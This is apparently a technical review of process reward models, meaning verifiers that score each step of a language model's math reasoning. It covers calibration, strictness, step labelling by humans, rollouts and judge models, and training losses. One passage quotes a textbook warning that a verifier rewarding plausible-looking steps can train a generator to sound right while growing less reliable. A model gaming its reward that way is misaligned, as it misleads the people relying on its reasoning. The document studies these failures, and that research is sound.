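# Calibration and bias of process verifiers that score intermediate reasoning steps

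## What a process verifier does and what its score can mean

A process verifier is a model that checks another model's reasoning one step at a time. Large language models usually solve a mathematics problem by writing out intermediate steps before the answer. A process verifier reads those steps in order and either scores each one or identifies the first incorrect step. Much of the literature calls it a process reward model, or PRM, because developers often use its scores as rewards in training. The model that wrote the solution is called the generator. Most of the research concerns mathematics, where final answers are easy to check, though *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also lists applications in code, robotics and agents.

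### A worked example

Pens cost 3 dollars and notebooks cost 5. Mia buys four pens and six notebooks and pays with a 50-dollar note. How much change does she get? Suppose a generator writes this:

1. Four pens cost 4 × 3 = 12 dollars.
2. Six notebooks cost 6 × 5 = 30 dollars.
3. Together that makes 12 + 30 = 43 dollars.
4. The change is 50 − 43 = 7 dollars.

Step 3 is wrong because the total is 42, so Mia should get 8 dollars back. A final-answer checker compares the solution's answer, 7, with the reference answer, 8, and returns "incorrect". It needs the reference answer, doesn't show where the solution went wrong, and would pass a solution in which two mistakes cancelled out.

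A scalar verifier returns a number for each step, perhaps 0.98, 0.97, 0.06 and 0.10. To build one, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, took a language model, removed the layer that predicts the next word, and put in its place two linear layers that produce a score at the last token of each step. Turning scores into a verdict takes a cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.5, step 3 is the first to fail. (Some authors, among them those of the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), call such models discriminative.)

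A generative verifier writes out its check. It might note that 12 and 30 make 42, not 43, and then give the position of the first wrong step. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a format that counts steps from zero, so the output is 2 if the first error is in the third step, and −1 if every step is correct. An ordinary instruction-tuned model can do this from a prompt, with no special training. Some models fall in between. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) uses the probability that a language model assigns to a special "no error" token as the score, so the user gets a number but no explanation.

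Step 4 is hard to label because its subtraction is right but starts from a wrong total. *ProcessBench* (2024), a benchmark for finding errors in mathematical solutions, tests only whether the earliest error is found, because the correctness of later steps is debatable. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) avoids this problem by labelling the solution up to each step instead of the step alone. Once an error occurs, the solution up to any later step also counts as wrong. Under that convention, the score of 0.10 for step 4 is appropriate.

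### Early work on process supervision

The comparison between checking steps and checking answers goes back to *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, by Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022). They trained reward models on grade-school word problems to output "correct" or "incorrect" after each step, and varied how the steps were labeled. For the outcome-supervised model, every step was labeled by whether the solution's final answer was right. For the process-supervised model, people marked the first major mistake, and each step was labeled by whether all steps up to that point were correct.

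When Uesato and colleagues used the two models to choose among 96 sampled solutions per problem, the error rates were nearly equal, at 14.8% with the outcome-supervised model and 14.1% with the process-supervised one. More surprisingly, the outcome-supervised model's scores matched the human step labels 85% of the time but matched the outcome labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally. They also warned that this result might be specific to mathematics, where bad steps seldom lead to right answers, although one of their generators produced the step "there are 2 days in a day" and still arrived at the right number of face masks.

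*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) used harder, competition-style problems and a far larger set of human step labels, released as PRM800K. The process verifier picked one solution out of 1,860 for each of 500 test problems, and 78.2% of its picks had the right answer, a much higher share than an outcome-supervised model or a majority vote achieved. The two reward models had trained on different solutions, so this was not a clean comparison. The team therefore ran a smaller experiment on identical solutions, with the large verifier replacing human labellers, and process supervision did better at every training set size. They attributed the difference from the DeepMind result to scale, arguing that a little process supervision does about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and that more process supervision does better.

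### Step correctness and success probability

The labels in these experiments stand for different quantities, and a verifier's score can be an estimate of either.

**Step correctness** is whether a step is valid given the problem and the steps before it. A step is either correct or not, so a score of 0.7 reflects the verifier's uncertainty, and a perfect verifier would output only 0 or 1.

**Success probability** is the chance that a given generator, continuing from the steps so far, reaches the right final answer. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition and estimates the probability by sampling many continuations (rollouts) and taking the fraction that end correctly. Under this definition, a score of 0.7 can be exactly right for one generator but wrong for another, even when the written steps are the same.

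Scores for step correctness and scores for success probability can rank the same steps in opposite orders. Suppose a weak generator writes a valid step on a hard problem and succeeds from there 30% of the time. On another problem, a generator writes a wrong step but notices the error and backtracks often enough to succeed 40% of the time. A perfect judge of step correctness scores the valid step 1 and the wrong step 0, while a perfect estimator of success probability scores them 0.3 and 0.4. No cutoff on the success scores passes the valid step and fails the wrong one. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) treats both cases as label noise that arises when developers use rollouts to decide whether a step is correct.

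Comparing the scores before and after each step helps somewhat to identify errors. If success probability fell from 0.32 to 0.30 at the valid step and from 0.90 to 0.40 at the wrong one, the larger drop would point to the wrong step. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) classifies steps this way, by subtracting the score at the end of the previous step. The method still depends on the generator, because the score barely drops at a wrong step if the generator nearly always repairs its own mistakes.

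The readings coincide under one assumption. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) models a solution as a series of steps, each of which may enter a "wrong state" from which the right answer cannot be reached. If a solution can fail only by entering such a state, and can never leave it, then the probability of a right final answer is the product, over all steps, of the probability that each step is sound given that the earlier ones were. This assumption does not hold for the generator that recovers 40% of the time.

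Papers define "process reward model" differently. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) defines it by step correctness and notes that others define it as an estimate of eventual success. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026), from the same month, uses the second definition. Zhang and colleagues would reserve the name for models that judge correctness and call the others value models, a term from reinforcement learning. That usage seems clearer for mathematics, but it is harder to maintain for software agents. As *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out, it is often unclear what would make a single agent action correct, and developers have to estimate the action's value from the outcome.

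### Putting the scores to use

In best-of-N, the generator writes N complete solutions and the user keeps the one that the verifier scores highest. Beam search applies the verifier while solutions are still incomplete. The generator proposes several next steps for each partial solution, and only the highest-scoring partial solutions are continued. In reinforcement learning, the score becomes a reward for the generator. For example, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the logarithm of the probability that the step is correct. With the scores in the worked example, step 1 would receive a reward of about −0.02 and step 3 about −2.8. The textbook warns that a verifier that rewards plausible-looking steps can teach a generator to sound right while becoming less reliable.

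Best-of-N needs one score per solution, and how to combine the step scores depends on what they mean. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, which makes sense for step correctness because the product estimates the probability that every step is right. The product also slightly penalises length, since ten steps at 0.99 give 0.90 and twenty give 0.82. If the scores are success probabilities, multiplying them is a mistake because the last score is already the estimate for the whole solution. For example, if a generator has an even chance of success after each of three steps, the last score is 0.5 but the product is 0.125. Zhang and colleagues tested several verifiers and found that the last score worked best for those trained on rollout estimates, while the product or the minimum worked better for those trained on judgements of the steps themselves.

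### Verdicts and errors

Once there is a cutoff, or a written verdict, each judgement falls into one of four cells.

| | The step or solution is correct | The step or solution is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The verifier passes it** | true acceptance | false acceptance |
| **The verifier fails it** | false rejection | true rejection |

A verifier asked to find the first error may correctly reject a wrong solution but identify the wrong step. Zhou and colleagues count this separately as inaccurate step identification. Benchmarks such as ProcessBench give no credit for such a rejection, so a verifier's accuracy on wrong solutions can be lower than its rate of rejecting them.

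Many papers write "false positive" and "false negative" instead, but they disagree about which class is positive. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of very hard mathematics, the true positive rate is accuracy on correct samples, so a false positive is an error that the verifier accepted. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification* gives erroneous steps the label 1 and calls that the positive label, so a false positive is a sound step that the verifier flagged. Lightman and colleagues use "false positive" for wrong solutions that their verifier rated as correct, and elsewhere for solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning. From here on, this report uses "false acceptance" for passing something wrong and "false rejection" for failing something correct, whatever terms the original papers used. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong items that pass, and the false rejection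 rate is the share of correct items that fail.

### Discrimination, strictness and calibration

A verifier can be bad in several ways, which call for different remedies. **Discrimination** is how well its scores separate correct steps from wrong ones, whatever the cutoff. **Strictness** is its overall tendency to fail steps rather than pass them, and the opposite is leniency. These two correspond to sensitivity and criterion in signal detection theory, which models an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) defines sensitivity as the distance between the evidence for signal and the evidence for noise, measured in units of their spread, and the criterion as the threshold's position relative to the midpoint. **Calibration** is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, about 80% of the steps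 that a calibrated verifier scores at 0.8 are correct.

Three hypothetical verifiers show that each property can fail while the other two hold. Each verifier scores 200 steps, of which 100 are correct and 100 are wrong.

| Verifier | Scores given, with the share of those steps that are correct | Cutoff | False acceptance | False rejection | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 steps at 0.60 (60%), 100 at 0.40 (40%) | 0.5 | 40% | 40% | discrimination |
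| B | 100 at 0.90 (90%), 50 at 0.20 (20%), 50 at 0.00 (0%) | 0.1 | 50% | 0% | strictness |
| C | 100 at 0.99 (90%), 50 at 0.40 (20%), 50 at 0.30 (0%) | 0.5 | 10% | 10% | calibration |

Verifier A's scores are calibrated and its errors are balanced, but it barely separates correct steps from incorrect ones. Verifier B's scores are good, but its cutoff is so low that it accepts half the wrong steps. Raising the cutoff to 0.5 brings both error rates to 10%. Verifier C ranks the steps exactly as B does and its verdicts are sensible, but all its scores are too high. That may not matter for best-of-N or beam search with a single verifier, because, as Park and colleagues point out, these methods need only the order of the scores, and any strictly increasing transformation of the true success probability preserves that order. It matters a good deal to someone who reads a score of 0.30 as a 30% chance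 that the step is correct, because none of the steps that C scores at 0.30 are correct.

Moving the cutoff fixes B and relabelling the scores fixes C, but neither helps A. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) reports the same limit in practice. Its calibration method is limited by the ranking quality of the underlying verifier and cannot recover useful estimates from unreliable signals. A verifier can also be well calibrated without being able to tell correct steps from incorrect ones. For example, one that gave each of these 200 steps a score of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated on them.

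On Omni-MATH, the hardest part of ProcessBench, Zhang and colleagues found that a verifier trained on an open set of rollout labels passed 95.0% of the fully correct solutions but located the first error in only 4.0% of the wrong ones. Another verifier, EurusPRM-Stage2, passed 19.1% of the correct solutions and located the first error in 23.1% of the wrong ones. The first verifier seems lenient and the second seems poor at distinguishing correct steps from incorrect ones, but results at a single cutoff cannot show whether the lenient verifier would find more errors at a stricter cutoff or would only reject more steps indiscriminately.

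These terms are also used more loosely than the definitions suggest. Zhou and colleagues call generative verifiers "poorly calibrated" when they mean too lenient or too critical. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, objects that standard calibration metrics conflate a model's ability to tell right from wrong with its tendency towards confident or cautious answers. Calibration also depends on what the score is supposed to predict. Park and colleagues found that leading process verifiers often overestimate success probability, but one of the models they tested was the Qwen team's, whose training labels are meant to mark whether a step is correct. Even a perfect judge of step correctness would sometimes overestimate success probability. It would score the valid step from the weak generator at 1, although the generator would go on to succeed only 30% of the time.

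## Labelling the steps

To train a process verifier, a developer needs solutions with labelled steps. People can write the labels, a program can infer them from rollouts, or another language model can judge the steps. All three methods produce errors. A verifier becomes lenient if it is trained on labels that mark wrong steps as correct, and strict if the labels mark correct steps as wrong. Random errors in both directions mostly make it worse at distinguishing correct steps from wrong ones.

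### Human labels

PRM800K, OpenAI's set of human step labels, has three grades: positive, neutral and negative. Lightman and colleagues told labellers to grade a step neutral if it was appropriate, reasonable and correct, and contained only computations that are easy to verify. A positive step also had to move the solution forward. Every other step was negative. Taken literally, these instructions make a correct step negative whenever its arithmetic is hard to check. The neutral grade let the team postpone deciding how to treat ambiguous steps. When the team later used the verifier to choose among solutions, counting neutral steps as positive worked best.

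Other labelling rules are similarly strict. *VersaPRM* (2025), which covers several subjects besides mathematics, grades a step BAD if it takes extensive effort to verify. But a logical approach can count as GOOD even if it leads in the wrong direction.

For most of PRM800K, labellers read a complete solution from the top and stopped at the first negative step. In the example with the pens and notebooks, they would mark steps 1 and 2 positive, mark step 3 negative, and leave step 4 unlabelled. Labellers could see the correct final answer but not a worked solution. Before this main phase, each labeller had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions, so some disagreement over individual steps surely remains in the data.

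The team collected most labels in ten rounds and retrained its verifier between rounds. In each round, it showed labellers the solutions that the current verifier rated highest among those with a wrong final answer. The verifier had to be mistaken about at least one step in each of these solutions, so the labels concentrated on its false acceptances.

Because of this selection, only 14.2% of the solutions in PRM800K are correct, but 73.1% of the steps are. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that one wrong step makes a whole solution wrong, while all the steps before it still count as correct. If the first error in a ten-step solution is at step 8, the solution contributes seven correct steps and one wrong one. By contrast, in a small early phase where labellers graded several alternatives for each step, 85.1% of the solutions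 ended correctly but only 58.6% of the steps were correct.

If a developer counts neutral labels as positive, the share of positive labels may rise from 73.1% to around 90%. The filtered dataset has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, and roughly 64,000 of those solutions are wrong. If each wrong solution has one negative label, only about 8% of the labels are negative, so most of the labels that aren't positive are probably neutral. Agrawal and colleagues blame this kind of imbalance for verifiers that give wrong steps too much credit.

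### Labels from rollouts

Human labels are expensive, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with rollouts. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer, which is success probability rather than step correctness. To label a step, a model called the completer produces several rollouts from that point, and a program compares each final answer with the reference answer. If c of k rollouts succeed, the two possible labels are:

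- soft label = c/k, the share of rollouts that succeed
- hard label = 1 if c is at least 1, and 0 otherwise

Wang and colleagues used eight rollouts per step and trained their verifier on hard labels. They also hand-labelled 160 steps from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. On these steps, hard labels based on four rollouts were right 86% of the time. Accuracy fell with more rollouts, and the team linked the drop to false acceptances.

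More rollouts can make hard labels worse, because a single successful rollout is enough to make the label positive. If each of k rollouts independently succeeds with probability p, the label is positive with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 0.1 and k = 8, this is 1 − 0.9^8, or about 0.57, so a step from which the completer succeeds only one time in ten gets a positive label more often than not.

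| Success probability p | Chance of a positive hard label, 4 rollouts | 8 rollouts | 32 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

A wrong step is labelled positive if any rollout repairs the mistake and reaches the correct answer. With eight rollouts, this will almost always happen if the completer repairs that mistake 40% of the time. A correct step in a hard problem is labelled negative if every rollout fails. If each rollout has a 10% chance of success, eight rollouts will give 43% of correct steps a negative label. Adding rollouts reduces the number of correct steps labelled negative but increases the number of wrong steps labelled positive, so no number of rollouts removes both errors.

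Soft labels average p however many rollouts there are, so they don't inflate in this way. With eight rollouts, their standard error is about 0.11 at p = 0.1 and 0.18 at p = 0.5. Wang and colleagues found that soft labels moved closer to the human labels as rollouts increased. But a soft label still measures success probability, so a correct step on a hard problem gets a low label.

Zhang and colleagues tested stricter thresholds for the hard label, using eight rollouts per step on 3 million training examples. The trained verifiers got worse as the share of successful rollouts required for a positive label rose, and the team recommends labelling a step positive if any rollout succeeds. On its data, marking correct steps as wrong on hard problems apparently did more damage than accepting wrong steps that the completer could repair.

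*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced OmegaPRM, a method that uses binary search to look for the first error in a solution with a wrong answer. It runs eight rollouts from the middle of the solution. If any reaches the correct answer, the method treats the first half as correct and searches the second half. If none does, it searches the first half. For the same computation, binary search and the reuse of earlier rollouts together produced 75 times as many labels as checking every step.

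In a binary search, one wrong label can also cause other steps to be mislabelled. If the completer recovers from an error in the first half, the search moves to the second half, and every step up to the midpoint is labelled correct, including the error. If the completer fails after a sound first half, the search labels a correct step as the first error. To reduce both kinds of noise, Luo and colleagues removed questions that were too easy or too hard for the model. A completer repairs nearly any mistake on an easy question and fails after nearly any step on a hard one.

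These teams disagree about whether to train on soft or hard labels. Wang and colleagues saw no substantial difference. Luo and colleagues found that soft labels gave 70.1% accuracy at classifying steps, against 63.3% for hard labels. Zhang and colleagues found little difference on raw rollout labels, but a clear advantage for hard labels once they had filtered out doubtful examples. They argue that a soft label below 1 on a correct step blurs the boundary the verifier is supposed to learn. This fits their results but does not explain why soft labels did better for Luo and colleagues.

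The 86% label accuracy in *Math-Shepherd* is probably optimistic for new problems. Wang and colleagues took the 160 steps from GSM8K's training set, and they had trained their completer on an expanded version of that set. When they trained a completer without the questions in the sample, its labels were markedly worse.

The method is lenient towards a flawed step in a solution that reaches the right answer, because the solution itself counts as a successful continuation from that step. ProcessBench includes 259 such solutions to Omni-MATH problems. A verifier that Zhang and colleagues trained on the Math-Shepherd labels located the flawed step in 1.2% of them, compared with 28.2% for one trained on PRM800K. When the team checked solutions with right answers by hand, flawed reasoning was more common on harder problems, so this labelling error is more frequent where a verifier would be most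 useful.

Rollout labels can work outside mathematics if a program can check the outcome. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) applies them to writing software tests, and usually labels a step by comparing its success rate with those of the steps before it. A hand check of 450 labels confirmed 404. The threshold for this relative progress sets how strict the labelling is, and a low threshold may let in noisy positive labels.

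### Judge models and consensus filtering

A language model can also judge a solution's steps directly, without rollouts. Zhang and colleagues compared verifiers trained on rollout, judge and human labels. In the most controlled comparison, they labelled the same 860,000 solutions twice, once with rollouts from Qwen's mathematical models and once with verdicts from a general model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. They trained other verifiers on the open Math-Shepherd data and on PRM800K.

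The table gives their results on the easiest and hardest parts of ProcessBench. "Located" is the share of wrong solutions in which the verifier found the first error, and "passed" is the share of correct solutions that it accepted. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, averaged here over all four parts of the benchmark.

| Training labels | Examples | GSM8K: located | GSM8K: passed | Omni-MATH: located | Omni-MATH: passed | Average F1 |
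|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 46.4% | 95.9% | 4.0% | 95.0% | 28.9 |
| Rollouts (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 62.3% | 91.2% | 12.1% | 54.4% | 40.1 |
| Judge (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 44.0% | 99.0% | 22.3% | 95.4% | 46.5 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 53.1% | 95.3% | 29.8% | 86.3% | 56.5 |

When trained on the same solutions, the verifier with rollout labels was much stricter on hard problems than the one with judge labels, and it rejected almost half of the correct Omni-MATH solutions. This is expected from the arithmetic when completers often fail after correct steps. The strictness can also explain why the verifier located fewer errors, because a verifier that flags a correct step early on gets no credit for the real error later in the solution. On GSM8K, where completers seldom fail, the rollout-trained verifier located more errors than the judge-trained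 one.

Verifiers trained on rollout labels are not always strict, however. The one trained on Math-Shepherd data was extremely lenient on the same problems. The two rollout datasets differ in their problems, solutions and completers, so the comparison can't show which of these reversed the bias.

A judge that misses an error labels the step as correct, so the judge's leniency probably carried over to the verifier. On Omni-MATH, the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, passed 90.9% of correct solutions and located the error in 36.6% of wrong ones. The verifier trained on its labels was more lenient, passing 95.4% and locating 22.3%. The verifier was also more lenient than the judge on GSM8K, where the judge passed 96.9% and located 62.8%.

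Human labels gave the best F1 with the fewest examples, even though PRM800K covers only the MATH dataset of competition problems. It would be too quick to credit the labellers alone. OpenAI's solutions came from a different generator, and the team had picked them to fool a verifier. Either difference could account for some of the advantage. (The ranking changed when Zhang and colleagues used the same verifiers for best-of-N, which they took as evidence against best-of-N as a test of step checking.)

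Zhang and colleagues then combined rollouts with the judge. Their **consensus filtering** keeps a solution only if both methods agree on where the first error is, or that there isn't one. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions survived. A verifier trained on this smaller set did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge labels.

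Filtering works well against errors that only one method makes. If every rollout from a correct step on a hard problem fails but the judge accepts the step, the methods disagree and filtering removes the solution. This eliminates much of the strictness in rollout labels. A flawed step keeps its positive label if the completer can recover from it and the judge also misses the flaw, so the remaining errors should lean towards leniency. Filtering probably also removes more hard problems than easy ones, because both methods are least reliable on hard problems.

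Still, a verifier can outperform the model that judged its training data. The Qwen team's released 7-billion-parameter verifier, trained on filtered hard labels, reached an average F1 of 73.5, against 61.2 for its judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. On Omni-MATH, the verifier accepted 83.0% of correct solutions and located the error in 55.2% of wrong ones. On the 259 Omni-MATH solutions with right answers but flawed steps, it located 56.0% of the errors.

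How well a judge works outside mathematics depends on the kind of step. *PRO-Step* (2026) uses a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, as the judge to label the steps of systems that search for documents and then answer questions. The research team labelled 50 of the systems' runs themselves and agreed with the judge on 84% of steps. A second audit compared the judge with a frontier model, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.82 for answers and 0.52 for searches, but only 0.12 for reasoning steps. Reasoning steps made up a tenth of that audit, and the criterion for them, whether a thought adds new useful information, is subjective enough that two labellers can disagree without either being wrong.

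### Labelling without a reference answer

Labelling steps with rollouts requires a reference answer, and many judges are given one too. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, asked whether more checking could replace the reference answer. They sampled eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems and had a judge, Qwen3-32B, check every solution 16 times without seeing the answer. Their best method, step-level consistency, takes a majority vote on each step, then trains the verifier on one written check that matches the vote on every step.

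The resulting verifier reached an F1 of 67.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 66.4 for one trained on reference-guided labels, for which the judge could see the correct answer. The gap was wider for verifiers that write out their reasoning, at 65.7 compared with 63.2.

Rahman and colleagues attribute the result to anchoring. A judge that knows the final answer is right tends to pass the flawed steps that led to it, and a judge that knows the answer is wrong tends to fail sound steps. These errors could cancel out in the overall pass rate while still making the judge worse at telling sound steps from flawed ones. PRM800K's labellers also saw the final answer, so they may have been biased in the same way, although OpenAI showed it to help them resolve their own misunderstandings.

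The anchoring account is plausible, but the F1 scores don't establish it. The reference answer helped on balance, since labels from a single check without it gave an F1 of only 63.9, but voting helped more. A direct test would compare the judge's step labels with human ones, separately for solutions with right and wrong answers. Giving the reference answer to all 16 checks would also help separate the benefit of voting from the harm from anchoring.

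The evidence that voting improves the labels themselves is better. The researchers labelled 788 steps without seeing the synthetic labels. Their labels matched those from step-level consistency on 89% of the steps, compared with 76% for a single check. Voting also helped a weaker judge, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, raising its F1 from 61.8 to 65.1.

A majority vote over repeated checks corrects a judge's occasional leniency but reinforces its leniency on errors it usually misses. Suppose 15 independent checks each have a 30% chance of missing a certain wrong step. The majority then misses it only about 5% of the time. If each check has a 60% chance of missing it, the majority misses it about 79% of the time. Checks by one model are not independent in practice, so the gains from voting are smaller than in this example.

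### Choosing solutions and cleaning labels

A developer with a limited budget also has to decide which solutions to label. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) selects them using the verifier's own uncertainty. Its system, ActPRM, puts several scoring heads on one language model. It sends a solution to the judge, QwQ-32B, if the heads disagree or their average score is not confident enough on any step up to the first predicted error. In a test with 100,000 solutions, ActPRM reached an F1 of 67.3, the same as training on every label, with half the labelling. The team then applied it to 1,061,763 solutions, kept 563,030 for labelling, and reached an F1 of 75.0.

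This selection can leave confident false acceptances uncorrected, which matters for leniency. In the setting that Duan and colleagues preferred, a prediction counts as confident above 0.95. If every step of a solution scores 0.97 and the heads closely agree, the solution is not sent to the judge, even if one of the steps is wrong. The equal F1 with half the labelling suggests that the skipped labels would have added little overall, but a combined score may hide a small shift towards leniency. The labels that ActPRM does collect also contain the judge's errors, though QwQ-32B is a fairly strong judge, with an average F1 of 81.6.

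OpenAI's selection rule for PRM800K picks solutions that the verifier rates highly but whose answers are wrong, which are the cases that ActPRM skips. In smaller-scale experiments, Lightman and colleagues estimated that a similar rule made labelling 2.6 times as data-efficient as random selection. The rule requires knowing the right answers, and it finds few of the flawed solutions whose answers happen to be right.

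*SCAN* (2025) tries to reduce noise in rollout labels. It introduces a confidence measure to study where the noise occurs, then combines a labelling method that takes less compute with training designed to tolerate the remaining errors. However, confidence is a limited guide to bias in rollout labels, because if a completer nearly always repairs a certain mistake, the rollouts will consistently label the mistaken step as correct.

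Formal tools can check a step without testing whether a model could still reach the right answer from it. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) turns each step of a logic problem into a separate inference and tests its validity with Z3, an automated solver. For mathematics, a language model translates word problems into statements for the proof assistant Isabelle. Once a step is formalised, the check is not biased towards leniency or strictness. The remaining risk is in the translation, because a formal statement that looks faithful can be easier or harder to prove than the original step.

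## Training a verifier that outputs a number for each step

Once the steps have labels, the developer chooses a loss, a formula that measures how far the verifier's scores are from the labels, and trains the verifier to reduce it. Working out which score would minimize the loss, given unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, helps show what a trained score can mean.

### Cross-entropy and squared error

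Most developers of scalar verifiers use binary cross-entropy. For a step with label y (1 for correct, 0 for wrong) and a score q between 0 and 1, the loss is

−[y log q + (1 − y) log(1 − q)]

A score of 0.99 costs 0.01 if the step is correct and 4.6 if it is wrong.

Training steps that have the same representation in the verifier get the same score q. If their average label is m, their average loss is −[m log q + (1 − m) log(1 − q)], and its slope in q is (q − m) / (q(1 − q)). The slope is negative below m and positive above it, so the loss is lowest at q = m. For example, if seven of ten such steps have the label 1, the loss is lowest at a score of 0.7. The same holds for soft labels. In real data nearly every step is unique, and the network in effect averages over steps with similar representations.

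Squared error, (q − y)², has the same minimiser, q = m, because its average over the same steps is (q − m)² plus the variance of the labels, which does not depend on q.

The two losses still train differently. A verifier usually gets q by passing a raw score s through the sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^−s), which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. If a wrong step has a score of 0.99, the slope of cross-entropy in s is 0.99 and the slope of squared error is only 0.02, so squared error barely corrects confident mistakes. That may be why it did worse for Li and Li (2024), in *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, who trained verifiers with both losses on the Math-Shepherd data. In best-of-128 on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the cross-entropy verifier picked a right answer for 42.0%, 37.0% and 39.8% of problems with three different generators. The squared-error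 verifier managed 38.4%, 34.0% and 38.0%. (*The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) describes squared error as more sensitive to outliers. That is a fair warning for unbounded targets, but here the squared error on a step cannot exceed 1, while cross-entropy has no upper limit.)

### What the best score depends on

The best score for a step is its average label, so the score is calibrated only to the labels. If the completer succeeds from a step one time in ten, the best score is 0.10 with soft labels and 0.57 with hard labels from eight rollouts. With labels from a judge model, the best score is the chance that the judge passes the step.

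Some verifiers are trained on labels that are not probabilities. In *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, Lee, Hong and Lee (2026) score each step by how much it raises a language model's probability of the right answer relative to some wrong ones. They subtract the median score, divide by a measure of spread, and apply a sigmoid to get the label, then train with cross-entropy. A step with the median score gets the label 0.5 regardless of what fraction of the steps in the data are correct.

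A verifier's scores also depend on the share of correct steps in its training data. Suppose the verifier can detect only one relevant feature of a step, and this feature is twice as common among wrong steps as among correct ones. If 90% of the training steps are correct, the best score for a step with the feature is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or 0.82. If half of them are correct, it is 0.33. Each score is calibrated on its own training mix, but a cutoff of 0.5 accepts the step only in the first case.

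In this idealised setting, changing the share of correct steps in the training labels multiplies the odds of every score by the same factor. This changes how strict the verifier is but not how it ranks the steps, so moving the cutoff would undo the effect. Agrawal and colleagues are therefore only partly right to attribute verifiers' leniency to imbalanced labels. Imbalance may do more harm in real training, since a verifier trained on few wrong steps has less to learn from.

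### Comparing pairs of steps

A pairwise loss uses a right step and a wrong step that continue the same partial solution. With raw scores s⁺ for the right step and s⁻ for the wrong one, it is

−log σ(s⁺ − s⁻)

The pairwise logistic loss is 0.69 when two steps have the same score and 0.13 when the right step scores 2 higher. If a share f of comparisons favours one step over another, the average loss is lowest when the favoured step scores log(f / (1 − f)) higher, which is 2.2 for f = 90%. If the labels always favour the same step, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so no finite gap minimizes it.

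The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same number to both doesn't change it, even if that number varies by problem and prefix.

| | Right step | Wrong step | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix A | 2 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Prefix B | −1 | −3 | 0.13 |
| Prefix B with 3 added to both scores | 2 | 0 | 0.13 |

No single cutoff separates right steps from wrong ones using the scores in the first two rows. Any cutoff low enough to pass B's right step, at −1, also passes A's wrong step, at 0. Applying a sigmoid doesn't help, because B's right step still scores lower, at 0.27 against 0.50. Adding 3 to B's scores lets a cutoff of 1 sort all four steps correctly, but it doesn't change the loss. A trained network may happen to keep these offsets small, which a developer can check on labelled steps. Tuning the cutoff corrects only for an offset that all prefixes share.

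Agrawal and colleagues, who use this pairwise loss in their training method PRISM, argue that choosing the next step only requires the correct step to score higher than the alternatives. This is true if all the candidates continue the same partial solution. But best-of-N and beam search also compare solutions that diverged many steps earlier, and a pairwise loss on shared prefixes does not determine how those solutions rank against each other.

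### Ranking all the steps of a solution

Li and Li's method, the process Q-value model (PQM), ranks the steps within a solution. A step's value, Q, is the log-odds of reaching the right answer from that step. They assume that an ideal generator usually follows a correct prefix with another correct step, and that it is more likely to reach the right answer from a correct prefix than from a flawed one. Under these assumptions, values rise along the correct steps, fall along the wrong ones, and differ widely between the two groups. To test this, they used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to run 32 rollouts from every step of 256 solutions. Success rates were mostly above 0.5 after correct steps and below 0.15 after wrong ones.

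For each correct step t, the loss is

−log [ e^Q(t) / (sum of e^Q over the start and the correct steps up to t + sum of e^(Q + ζ) over the wrong steps) ]

The starting point, whose value is set to 0, has a similar term. The margin ζ, usually 2 or 4, keeps the loss high unless correct steps score well above wrong ones.

*Linking Process to Outcome* argues that scores from different solutions are not comparable, because shifting all the values in a solution would preserve their order. PQM's loss rules out such shifts by fixing zero, since correct steps must score above 0 and wrong ones below −ζ. But PQM also assigns every problem a value of 0 before the first step, which means even odds regardless of how hard the problem is.

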